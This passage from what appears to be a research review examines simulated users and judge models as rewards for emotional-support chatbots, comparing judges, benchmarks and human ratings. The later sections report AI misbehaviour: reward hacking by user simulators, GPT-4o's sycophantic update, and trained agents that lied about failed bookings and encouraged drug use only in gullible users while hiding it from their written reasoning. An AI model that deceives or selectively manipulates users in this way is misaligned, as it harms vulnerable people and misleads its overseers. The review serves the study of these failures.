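| Qwen3-8B, trained | +22.4 | +16.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | +3.4 | +5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | +28.7 | +18.9 |

Each simulated user ranks its own model higher than the other simulated user does. Out of 15 models, Qwen3-Max ranks third when it simulates the user and eleventh when DeepSeek-V4-Pro does, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks second when it simulates the user and tenth when Qwen3-Max does. For the other 13 models, the two rankings correlate at 0.93.

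The smaller trained agent kept about 90% of its improvement, gaining 44.8 points with the user from training and 40.3 with the new one. The larger agent kept only about half, with gains of 25.3 and 13.1. The trained 32-billion-parameter agent beats all 15 models on the leaderboard, including the leading commercial ones, when Qwen3-Max is the user, but seven of them beat it when the user is DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

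The agents must have learned some behaviours that Qwen3-Max in particular rewards. A general bias towards Qwen models doesn't explain the loss, because the untrained versions scored about the same with both users. The larger agent may have lost more because it started from a better position. The smaller agent had basic mistakes to correct, and any reasonable user would reward correcting them. Once those mistakes are gone, more of the remaining reward may depend on one model's preferences. Two agents are too few to establish this, but Goodhart's law would predict it.

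The smaller agent lost the most points in scenarios about comforting someone (9.1) and building rapport (8.2), and fewer in those about repairing trust and holding a boundary. *EIBench* suggests that the two models may disagree more about warmth than about concrete behaviour such as admitting a mistake. If so, an emotion score is a safer reward where good support consists of actions a reader could identify.

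### RLVER under three new judges

RLVER's best agent scored 79.2 on RLVER's own test, with DeepSeek-V3 simulating the users as it had in training. Huang and colleagues later ran RLVER on SAGE's test with three other models as judges. The table compares their results with the original ones.

| Judge | Untrained | RLVER | Gain | Reached 100 | Ended below 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (original) | 13.3 | 79.2 | 66 | 42% | 9% |
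| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1 | 46.5 | 37 | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6 | 53.1 | 46 | 24% | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.9 | 65.0 | 33 | 0% | 1% |

The original figure may come from a different agent. In describing the methods they compared, Huang and colleagues don't specify which of RLVER's four agents they used, and those agents originally scored between 61.7 and 79.2. The drop could therefore be from 15 to 33 points under DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and there may be no drop under GPT-5.5.

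The judge's role may differ too. In SAGE, the model that gives the score also plays the user. If Huang and colleagues kept that design, each row of the table reflects different conversations as well as a different scorer. If they didn't, the new judges scored users played by another model. Either way, the table doesn't show how the four judges would score the same transcripts.

With those reservations, the result is better for RLVER than the falling scores suggest. Under every judge, the trained model scored far above the untrained one and kept at least half of its original gain. An agent that had learned only to please DeepSeek-V3 would have done much worse.

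Scores from different judges aren't directly comparable. GPT-5.5 gave RLVER's agent 65.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 53, but GPT-5.5 apparently uses the middle of the scale more, since it gave the untrained model 32 and never gave RLVER's agent 100. The gap between RLVER and Kardia-R1 also varied. RLVER was only 1.5 points ahead with GPT-5.5 (65.0 to 63.5), but 21 points ahead with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 26 with Gemini. A developer who set a target of 60 before release would approve RLVER's agent if GPT-5.5 were the judge and reject it under either of the other two new judges.

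RLVER's results are weaker on other tests. On EMPA, the test of long support conversations that MICA used, RLVER scored 26.1 under DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with 15.4 for the untrained model. It scored 14.7 against 16.0 under Gemini and 19.2 against 23.0 under GPT-5.5, so training showed no benefit under two of the three judges. On EQ-Bench3, RLVER stayed within 2 points of the untrained model under every judge. The only clear gain outside SAGE's test came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a relative of the DeepSeek-V3 model that played the users in training. The two models may score responses similarly, but that can't fully explain the results, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro was also the harshest of the new judges on SAGE's test.

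### Other judges for MICA and CARE

*MICA* changed judges between training and testing. Its environment originally used Gemini 2.5 Pro to play the user, score the replies and direct the scenario. To save money, *MICA* replaced it with Qwen3-235B for training, and acknowledged some differences in preference between the two models. Gemini then scored the main test, where the 7-billion-parameter agent's score rose by 42.5 points. Because Gemini had supplied none of the training reward, this large gain is good evidence that the reward measured much the same thing under both judges.

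The measured gain still depends on which model is the judge. When Huang and colleagues reproduced MICA, their agent scored 52.1 on EMPA with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, 28.1 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 25.4 with GPT-5.5.

Written criteria did not solve this problem for CARE. A smaller DeepSeek model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, applied CARE's rubrics during training. The results below are for CARE used within RLVER's training method.

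| Judge on EMPA | Untrained | CARE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.4 | 95.8 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0 | 83.5 | 68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.0 | 38.4 | 15 |

CARE ranked first under all three judges, so its advantage over the other methods isn't specific to one judge. But the gain was five times as large under the judge most closely related to the one used in training as it was under GPT-5.5. Part of this difference comes from GPT-5.5's lower scoring in general, since it also gave every other agent low scores on this test.

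For some qualities, the judges' scores even move in opposite directions. Training with CARE raised the agent's warmth score on EQ-Bench3 from 9.4 to 10.0 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, but lowered it from 9.7 to 7.8 with GPT-5.5. With Gemini, the score rose from 7.1 to 7.2, which is well within the variation between runs.

### What keeps training steady

A readable reward doesn't prevent training from collapsing. Wang and colleagues trained two PPO agents with the same simulated users and emotion score, but only the one without planning collapsed. The difference came from the agents' instructions. The team also added one training term to keep replies varied and another to reward imitating successful ones, so the emotion score wasn't the only thing keeping training stable.

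*EIBench* needed a floor on GRPO's standard deviation to keep training stable. The same floor would work with a satisfaction estimator or a judge model, because the instability comes from GRPO rather than from the source of the reward.

Simulated users may go out of date more slowly than learned preference models. The preference model behind Meta's AI characters lost much of its accuracy within a month. A general-purpose language model playing a user has not been fitted to one chatbot's old replies, so it should judge new ones more reliably. This is plausible, but RLVER did not test it. DeepSeek-V3 supplied both the reward and the scores that tracked progress, so the scores would still have risen if its judgement had worsened as the agent's replies became more unusual.

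A second scorer would reveal this kind of decline. The developer could save the agent every 50 steps, test each saved version with an unrelated model playing the users in a fixed set of scenarios, and compare the resulting scores with the training scores. If the training score keeps rising while the other levels off, further training is probably fitting the agent to the scorer. Mahmoud and colleagues found this pattern with rubrics. The check adds little computation because the second model runs only in occasional tests, and it works for any of the four sources. It can't detect a bias that both models share, such as overrating flattery.

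### The missing side-by-side experiment

To show that an emotion score avoids the faults of a learned reward, a team would have to train two agents from the same model, with the same simulated users and problems, and vary only the reward. One agent would receive the simulated user's final emotion score, and the other a score from an estimator trained on people's ratings of similar conversations. Scorers that took no part in training, ideally including people, would then judge both agents and check for reward hacking. Wang and colleagues did not train an agent on a learned reward model. They support their case against such models with argument and with the finding that their agents' replies didn't simply get longer.

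Huang and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison of explicit and learned rewards when they replace the CARE rubric with what they call a "scalar reward model". The label is misleading here because the reward is MICA's, which rests on three needs that a person can read. The experiment therefore compares two explicit rewards, and its result isn't evidence for or against learned ones.

PERM's experiments include agents trained with explicit and learned rewards, though not under equal conditions. On EQ-Bench3, the agent trained with a general-purpose learned reward model scored only half a point higher than RLVER's released agent. The first was trained on single replies and the second on whole conversations about other scenarios, so the near tie could hide a real difference in either direction. But it is no evidence that replacing a learned reward with a simulated user's mood produces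 a better agent outside the simulator.

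## Checking simulated satisfaction against real people

Language models may agree with each other but not with people, so a developer also has to compare the simulated scores with people's reactions. The comparisons so far range from giving a language model a psychological questionnaire to having people take the simulated user's place in thousands of conversations.

### A questionnaire no person filled in

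RLVER's main evidence for its emotion score is SAGE's correlation of 0.82 with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory. This questionnaire covers four qualities of a helper: understanding the client's feelings, showing respect and affection, being sincere, and maintaining goodwill toward the client regardless of what they feel or do.

Zhang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 fill in the questionnaire, using the thoughts of users it had simulated, instead of asking real clients. The correlation between the emotion score and the questionnaire ratings therefore involves no human feelings. If a simulated user thinks "she really gets me" after empty flattery that a real person would see through, both the emotion score and the rating for understanding go up.

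A second correlation, of 0.79, has the same weakness. It is between the emotion score and ratings of the conversations for natural flow, attentiveness and depth of connection. These ratings are at least based on the dialogue rather than the character's private thoughts, but DeepSeek-V3 produced them too, using criteria that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote.

### Agreement on up or down

Zhang and colleagues checked the direction of the emotion score's changes against people's judgments. The four annotators who had assessed whether the simulated user's thoughts were reasonable also judged whether the score should go up or down in each of the 100 dialogue contexts, using the same information as the simulated user. The direction of the simulated user's change matched an individual annotator's answer 85.3% of the time on average, and the majority's answer 90% of the time. The annotators agreed with one another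 78.5% of the time, so the simulated user agreed with a typical annotator at least as often as another annotator did.

This is SAGE's best evidence, but the question was easy. Random guesses would be right half the time, and always answering "up" would be right more often if most replies improved the character's mood.

The answers also don't measure the size of a change, which training depends on. In the earlier example with four chatbots, GPT-4o's reply raised the character's score by 10 points and o3's checklist raised it by 5. Suppose people thought the checklist should have raised it by 8 points and GPT-4o's reply by only 2. They would have agreed with the simulated user that both replies should raise the score, but GRPO would have given the larger advantage to the reply they liked less.

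### People in the simulated user's place

*EIBench* had 42 annotators hold the conversations themselves. Each received the profile of a simulated user, with a background, a way of speaking and a goal, and chatted as that person with two anonymous chatbots side by side. The annotator then chose the chatbot that had handled the situation better, considering both how it had made them feel and what the scenario called for, such as calming an angry customer. *EIBench* used the 4,416 choices to rank 15 models by Elo rating, a system from chess in which beating a strong opponent counts for more.

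The human ranking of chatbots had a correlation of 0.82 with the ranking from Qwen3-Max as the simulated user and 0.70 with the one from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each figure excludes the simulator's own model from the ranking. Part of this agreement comes from two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which people and both simulators ranked lowest. Recalculating from the published ranks without those two gives correlations of about 0.71 and 0.52. The simulators can therefore distinguish weak chatbots from strong ones, but are much less reliable at ranking the strong ones.

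The largest disagreements involve a few models. The table gives their ranks out of 15.

| Chatbot | People | Qwen3-Max as user | DeepSeek-V4-Pro as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9 | 10 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10 | 5 | 4 |

Both simulators underrated Gemini 3 Flash and overrated Kimi K2.6, so their close agreement with each other made them look more accurate than they were. Each simulator also ranked its own model well above where people ranked it.

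EIBench suggests some reasons, based on a sample of the conversations. The Gemini models often spoke as if they were on the user's side, with phrases like "let's figure this out together", while Claude spoke more like an outside helper. Kimi sometimes inserted an inner monologue into its replies, which several annotators found unnatural. If simulated users give little weight to these habits, training with those users does little to teach an agent to adopt or avoid them.

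Of these comparisons, this one is closest to RLVER's subject because its scenarios include comforting people in distress, but the annotators were acting out someone else's troubles. The team also kept only annotators who had matched experts' answers on more than 70% of the checked trial items, which made the choices more consistent but probably less varied than the public's would be. All 15 models were existing chatbots. The team reports no human choices between an agent trained on the simulated scores and its untrained version, so people have not confirmed the large gains from that training.

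### An index of likeness to real customers

Larger studies with people come from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 US adults to play airline passengers and shoppers. The tasks came from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent looks up and changes bookings or orders while following company policy. Three people attempted each of 165 tasks. Then 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.2.

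The team's User-Sim Index averages six scores, each from 0 to 100. Four of them compare habits: style, how customers give out information, how they ask for clarification, and how they react to errors. For each habit, the program calculates

similarity = 100 × 2 × (the lower rate) / (model's rate + people's rate)

For example, GPT-4o used words such as "please" or "thanks" in 49.0% of its messages and people did so in 15.3% of theirs, so the similarity is 100 × 30.6 / 64.3, or about 48. Equal rates would give 100.

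The fifth score compares how often the agent succeeds with simulated and real customers on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth compares the answers that simulated and real customers give to a short survey after each conversation. It equals 100 minus the average difference between their answers, expressed as a percentage of the scale.

DeepSeek-V3.1, a later version of the model that simulates RLVER's users, had the highest index of the 31 models. The table compares its index with the scores that groups of people got when the team measured them against one another.

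| Part of the index | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Giving information | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Asking for clarification | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reacting to errors | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Agent's success | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| Index | 76.0 | 92.7 |

Differences in style and ratings account for about two-thirds of the gap. The difference in style is the largest, but it matters less for a reward, since a simulated customer who writes too formally can still judge a reply correctly. The difference in ratings matters directly, but it may be smaller than it looks. The human figure of 97.4 probably comes from comparing group averages, because different people rarely agree to within 3% of a scale about separate conversations.

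A more capable model doesn't necessarily make a better simulated customer. GPT-4o-mini had a slightly higher index than GPT-4o (72.1 against 71.2), and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 66.0.

### Patient customers

People playing customers wrote three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. When asked for a name and postcode, one participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave both in full sentences, explained that it had forgotten the order number, and finished in three turns instead of eight. Simulated customers like this make the agent's job easier. The agent succeeded with them up to 77.8% of the time, 14 percentage points more often than with people.

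Zhou and colleagues also conclude that simulated customers lack realistic frustration. When the agent opened the wrong booking, a participant answered "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it. In the same situation, GPT-4o, simulating the customer, apologised, wrote that it wasn't sure which booking it meant, and told the agent to add three bags to the open one. Across all its conversations, GPT-4o changed its request or tried another approach in 19.1% of messages, compared with 8.4% for people.

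The examples are more convincing than the counts, because the program looks for certain words in every message, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini and people used emotional words equally often, in 1.3% of messages, and GPT-5-mini changed its approach less often than people did. Simulated customers can also overact. In one conversation, a customer played by GPT-4o wondered whether they were cursed with bad luck and begged for their next email address to work. It may be more accurate to say that real customers blame the agent, with remarks like "This is ridiculous", while simulated ones tend to blame themselves or fate.

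The human data may understate the difference between simulated and real users, because Zhou and colleagues kept only conversations that passed a GPT-5 check on whether the participant had played the role properly. In a trial, this check rejected 6 of 40 conversations that a researcher had found acceptable, and it may have removed some odd but genuine behaviour.

### Generous ratings

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 answer the survey about the same conversations that participants had rated. GPT-5.1's average answer was 1.11 steps higher than people's on whether the agent feels human-like, a question with only three possible answers (no, partially and yes). It was also 0.83 steps higher on a five-step question about using the agent again, but 0.15 steps lower on whether the task had succeeded.

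The effect on training depends on which conversations get the extra points. Adding the same amount to every score would have no effect under GRPO, but if GPT-5.1 added more for polished replies, training would make the agent more polished whether or not people cared. An average error can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't measure whether GPT-5.1 and the participants preferred the same conversations.

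People's ratings also disagreed with τ-bench's reward, which a program computes by comparing the final database with the expected one. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures. They considered it unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of the conversations that the program marked as successes. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall quality were almost the same for both groups of conversations.

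Some of this disagreement comes from known faults in the benchmark's tasks, and some may come from customers who, like the one with the broken kettle, didn't know what had happened in the database. The disagreement doesn't prove either side right, but a developer who wants both correct outcomes and customer satisfaction evidently has to measure the two separately.

### Some people are harder to simulate

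An average over all customers can hide large differences between groups. For *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, defined by how many times out of five a GPT-4o agent had succeeded with GPT-4o as the customer.

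With the American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, close to the 50% expected with simulated customers on the chosen tasks. The gap was much larger at individual levels of simulated success, averaging 15.1 percentage points across the six levels. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had always failed with the simulated customer, and with 39.0% on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

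Part of that gap is a statistical effect. With only five attempts, the agent probably failed some tasks every time through bad luck, and would have done better on them with any new customer. This effect can't explain the differences between groups of people, because the researchers compared every group with the same simulated results.

| American participants | Agent's success | Average gap from simulation |
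|---|---|---|
| Speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| Speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |

The difference in success was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 participants. Among people aged 18 to 34, the simulation was off by 18.9 points for both Indian participants and speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer who tested only with simulated customers would not see these differences.

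The developer might also try to fix the wrong problem. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the human ones. In most of the human failures, the customer had misunderstood something or followed only part of the instructions. Simulated customers did this less often.

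The agent's success rate also depended on which model simulated the customer. Across all 115 shopping tasks, it was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. The study measured only success, so it can't show whether simulated satisfaction is also less accurate for some groups.

### Predicting what one person will like

Participants in both customer-service studies were acting, whereas in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) worked with people who had needs of their own. They built MyScholarQA, a tool that infers a researcher's interests from a few chosen papers, suggests ways to tailor an answer, and writes a report on the scientific literature. In 90-minute interviews, 21 computer science researchers tried it with papers and questions they had brought.

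MyScholarQA had already done well in tests with simulated users and judge models. Across 1,044 judgements, the researchers were satisfied with 73% of what it produced. Their complaints about the rest included nine common faults that the earlier tests had missed. Some profiles described an interest or habit as broad when it applied to only a few of the researcher's papers. Some suggestions would have narrowed the report too much, and some reports were too vague to be informative.

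Balepur's team then tested whether judge models could predict these reactions. Four models received the same context as the researcher, along with a definition of the fault and six worked examples. For each item that a researcher had disliked, the test included two that the same person had liked, one of them chosen for its similar style. None of the models did significantly better than always guessing "liked", which would be right two-thirds of the time.

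The similar item was included to make the test hard, and a model trained on many such judgements might do better, though adding more examples to the prompt made little difference. The result is still a serious problem for simulated satisfaction, because the judges had to work out a real person's preferences from limited evidence, and here they couldn't. SAGE's simulated users never have to do this, since the prompt for each character contains its hidden intention and a list of what will please or annoy it.

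### What carries over to emotional support

The findings about short messages, missing blame and inflated success rates come from airline and shopping tasks, and Zhou and colleagues warn that they may not apply to open-ended social conversation. Some probably do apply, because a model is likely to keep an assistant's politeness and thoroughness even when it plays someone going through a breakup.

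Simulated users may also be too generous in emotional support, but this is much less certain. RLVER's characters are not easy to please, since the untrained agent drove 76% of them into the lowest band. Their prompts include rules for losing points, and EIBench tells its simulated users not to accept apologies or solutions too quickly. A real person might be more forgiving than these characters, especially towards a clumsy but clearly well-meant reply, so the simulated score could be either too low or too high.

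In a direct test, people with troubles of their own would talk to an agent and rate their mood after each reply, and the model that plays the simulated user would then score the same transcripts. Comparing the two sets of ratings would show whether the simulated user's scores change by the same amount as people's and whether they favor the same replies. Neither SAGE nor EIBench includes this comparison. The test would need safeguards, since some participants would be distressed and the agent's quality would be unknown.

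### Training simulated users to act like people

The easiest way to make a simulated user more lifelike is to change its prompt. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. It became less polite, as real customers are, but it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as they did and used fewer emotional words than before. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

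Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, used training instead. They first taught a model with 8 billion parameters to imitate the user's side of real conversations with chatbots. This made it sound natural, but it often left out parts of its task. They then trained it with GRPO and the reward

reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + ending)

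Quality is 0 if the simulated user copies its instructions, repeats itself or starts acting as the assistant, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the task's details that the simulated user mentions. Naturalness is 1 if a discriminator, a small network that separates real conversations from simulated ones, classifies the conversation as real. Ending is 0.2 if the simulated user leaves once it has mentioned every detail, and −0.2 if it leaves too soon. A simulated user that sounds real but leaves after mentioning four of five details would get a reward of 1 × (0.8 + 1 − 0.2) = 1.6.

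The discriminator needs regular retraining. When Gul and colleagues kept it fixed, the simulated user learned to pass as real by writing longer messages over fewer turns, so they retrained the discriminator on new simulated conversations every 25 steps. In the table, a conversation is natural if at least one of three detectors rates it as more likely real than not. A valid conversation must also cover at least 80% of the task, pass the quality check and end properly.

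| Source of the naturalness reward | Natural | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0% | 20.7% |
| Fixed discriminator | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| Judge model, scoring from 1 to 5 | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| Judge model, comparing with a real conversation | 24.5% | 7.0% |
| Regularly retrained discriminator | 71.8% | 46.2% |

Simulated users trained with the fixed discriminator or either judge model as a reward were less natural than those trained with no naturalness reward. This is reward hacking on the user's side. Retraining the discriminator worked because Gul and colleagues had plenty of real conversations to compare with. To keep an emotion score accurate in the same way, a developer would need people to rate the agent's new replies repeatedly.

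The finished model, UserLM-2.0, produced valid conversations more than three times as often as the best earlier simulated user, whose rate was 14.1%. Real conversations passed the same test 80.2% of the time. Most of the improvement came from staying on task, since the model already sounded natural in 68.2% of conversations before reinforcement learning. The standard for naturalness is lenient. A detector trained on UserLM-2.0's conversations gave them an average 9.4% chance of being real, compared with 25.3% for the version before reinforcement learning.

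Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, tried to imitate particular people. A judge model sees a person's earlier messages, the message they really wrote next and a simulated one. It scores from 1 to 7 how likely the simulated message is to be the real one, and the reward is

reward = (min(score, 5) − 1) / 6

A score of 4 means the judge can't tell the simulated message from the real one, and the reward is 0.5. Scores of 5, 6 and 7 all give a reward of 0.67. The team capped the reward because a simulator whose message seems more human than a real person's has probably exploited the judge.

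In a test with 360 participants, people took the simulated message for the real one 57% of the time in chatbot conversations (with a margin of error of 5 points) and 50% of the time in Reddit discussions. A perfect imitation would score 50%, so by the team's reasoning, the higher figure could mean the simulated messages were slightly exaggerated. Participants judged single messages, so the test didn't measure whether a simulated person would remain convincing through a long conversation.

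Simulated users that write like people don't necessarily give the same ratings as people. Zhou and colleagues tested four models that other teams had trained for user simulation or human-like behaviour. These scored between 61.6 and 72.8 on agreement with people's ratings, below DeepSeek-V3.1's 74.3. Claude 3 Haiku reached 78.3, although its style was the least human in the main comparison. UserLM-2.0 and the model trained with Turing rewards may behave more like real users than those four, but neither team tested how well its model predicts a person's satisfaction.

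## When a satisfied user has not been well served

Even a perfect measure of satisfaction is a good training target only if satisfied users have usually got what they needed. A developer who could measure each real customer's satisfaction exactly would avoid the generous ratings that language models tend to give when they stand in for people. But the kettle conversation would still get a high score, because the customer left happy, expecting a refund that never arrived.

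### Satisfied customers with failed tasks

Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, tested this at Amazon with simulated shop and airline conversations from τ²-bench, where success depends largely on the final state of the database. Three people from outside the project read 150 transcripts and rated their satisfaction with each from 1 to 7. They saw only the messages a customer would have seen, and didn't know which agent had written the replies or whether it had succeeded. They were told to rate how it felt to be served, not the mechanics.

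The raters were satisfied (5 or higher) with 40 of the conversations. In 23 of those, or 57.5%, the agent had failed the task. The failure rate across all 150 conversations was 57.3%, so the raters' satisfaction did not predict whether the customer had got what they asked for. The three raters agreed well with one another, so careless rating doesn't explain this. They also rated respect, clarity, helpfulness and whether they would come back. Depending on the question, the agent had failed in 56% to 64% of the conversations they rated highly.

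In one failure, a customer wanted every pending T-shirt order changed to a purple, small, V-necked version. The agent checked the customer's identity, listed the options and reported that the changes were complete, but it had missed one order. The raters gave this conversation 5.5 out of 7.

Bodhwani and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics tutoring, where 12 of the 31 conversations that people rated at least 8 out of 10 were verifiably wrong. In one conversation rated 10 out of 10, the problem asked how many passes 11 players make if each passes to every other player three times. The tutor correctly worked out that one player makes 30 passes, but then congratulated the student on a total of 165 when the correct answer is 330.

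The 57.5% has a margin of error of about 15 points because it is based on only 40 conversations. The correlation between satisfaction and success across all 150 is firmer evidence, and at −0.147 it leaves little room for a positive link in this sample. But the team selected the transcripts to include many failures, so the 57.5% doesn't estimate how often satisfied customers in general leave with nothing.

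### A judge with access to the records

Bodhwani and colleagues also had language models score about 3,700 conversations from 25 agents in two ways. In one, the model played an ordinary shopper and read only the visible messages. In the other, it played an operations supervisor who also saw the customer's task and the agent's tool calls, and who was told to put company policy and task completion first.

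| Who was satisfied | Failures among satisfied conversations | Failures among all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| People (150 transcripts) | 57.5% | 57.3% |
| Model as shopper (about 3,700) | 32.7% | 40.2% |
| Model as supervisor (about 3,700) | 20.0% | 40.2% |

The supervisor's approval halved the risk of failure. But the difference between 20.0% and 57.5% exaggerates its advantage over people, because the two figures come from different samples. On what appear to be the same 150 transcripts that people rated, 47.6% of the conversations the supervisor approved had failed with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, and 50.9% with GPT-5.5. Both are only a little below the overall failure rate of 57.3%.

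*GAUGE* attributes the supervisor's advantage to the evidence it could see. But the shopper and the supervisor also had different instructions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of seeing the records from that of being told to care about the task. Seeing the records also doesn't guarantee a correct verdict, since the supervisor gave the T-shirt conversation 7 out of 7.

Averaged over many conversations, the supervisor's scores ranked the 25 agents in almost the same order as their success rates (correlation 0.94). But when two agents' success rates were less than ten percentage points apart, the supervisor scored the worse agent higher 31% of the time, compared with 0.9% for agents further apart. As with SAGE's leaderboard, scores that rank agents reliably overall may not be reliable for the finer comparisons that training needs.

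### Agents broken on purpose

Bodhwani and colleagues ran one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, under 12 settings to see which scores would reflect a serious fault. Four settings deliberately crippled the model, for instance by cutting its output short or ending the conversation after a few steps. The table shows the average of the published results for each tier of settings, with all scores on a scale from 1 to 7.

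| Settings | Tasks completed | Model as supervisor | Model as shopper | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (3) | 66% | 4.26 | 4.66 | 3.85 |
| Medium (5) | 64% | 4.23 | 4.67 | 4.36 |
| Degraded (4) | 5% | 2.25 | 4.11 | 3.35 |

The satisfaction ratings from the model playing a shopper hardly changed when the agent stopped working. People's ratings did fall, although Bodhwani and colleagues describe satisfaction in general as nearly flat across the tiers. People scored three of the four degraded settings clearly below most of the other settings. They rated the fourth, an agent limited to six steps, at 4.64, higher than any of the good settings, even though it completed no tasks. Its conversations stopped partway through the job, and each message up to that point sounded helpful.

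The 150 transcripts seem to include these impaired agents, since every setting has a human rating. The main result therefore comes partly from faults that the researchers introduced. The raters also only read the transcripts and had nothing at stake. A real customer would discover the missing refund within days, so a survey sent a week later might track success much better than one at the end of the chat.

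Satisfaction also varied with the kind of customer. The agents succeeded equally often (38%) with anxious customers and with sceptical ones who haggled, but the satisfaction scores from the model playing the shopper differed by 1.2 points between the two. A fixed difference like this wouldn't affect GRPO, but it would mislead a developer who compared average satisfaction across groups of customers.

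### The flattering version of ChatGPT

Personal advice has no equivalent of the payment record, so an agent that pleases its users while harming them is harder to detect. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

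The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent information. OpenAI had found such ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer, and the company believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI published no experiment that isolates the new reward, so how much it contributed to the flattery is unknown.

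OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went with the users' response and released it. The company later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the numbers look good. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

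This case is especially awkward for satisfaction rewards because the satisfied users were real, so a more realistic simulated user would have approved the update too. The "bye" hack at Meta was obviously silly, but someone whose anger a chatbot has just endorsed may not notice anything wrong.

### Agents that learned whom to mislead

Five months before OpenAI's rollback, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) showed in simulation how much further this could go. The researchers had Llama 3, a small model with safety training, talk to simulated users who gave thumbs up or thumbs down. After each round, KTO, an algorithm that learns from examples marked good or bad, made the well-received replies more likely.

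In one set of scenarios, much like the kettle case, a user asks the agent to book a flight and the booking tool returns an error the user can't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the agent admitted the problem, so the agent learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to carry on as if it had never tried, or to talk the user out of the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather in New York.

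In another set of experiments, simulated users told a chatbot acting as a therapist that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence. At first all of them rewarded encouragement, and the agent was giving it within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues then made most of the users independent-minded and receptive to honest advice, leaving a minority whose profiles suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the agent learned to recognise them from their background and encourage only them. This behaviour would barely affect an average over all users, and the manipulative agents often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

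Williams and colleagues wrote the flaw into the feedback themselves, so their experiment can't show how many real people would reward an agent for encouraging them to take drugs. They claim only that some plausibly would. They also tested two remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training reduced the harm only slightly but improved safety test scores, which could give developers false confidence. Having a judge model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but the resulting agent sometimes manipulated users in subtler ways.

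Biddulph and Carroll (2026) later repeated the central result with a newer model, Qwen3-30B, in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*. They trained it on questions from people with delusional ideas, such as someone who suspects that the new streetlights are watching them. Notes on past conversations showed whether each person trusted AI or was sceptical of it. The reward favoured agreement for the trusting users and sensible answers for the sceptics. The model learned to agree with the trusting users, but its written reasoning rarely mentioned why it treated the two groups differently, so a developer who relied on that reasoning would usually have missed the strategy.

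Biddulph and Carroll also tried raising the reward without changing the model's weights. A second language model repeatedly rewrote the agent's instructions and kept the versions that scored better. Those instructions usually described the exploit in plain words, and deleting that description made the agent more honest. However, the model that deleted it had information about which exploit to look for. The exploits were also simple enough to write down as an instruction, which might not be true of a preference for a certain warm tone.

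### Users who want the agent to give way

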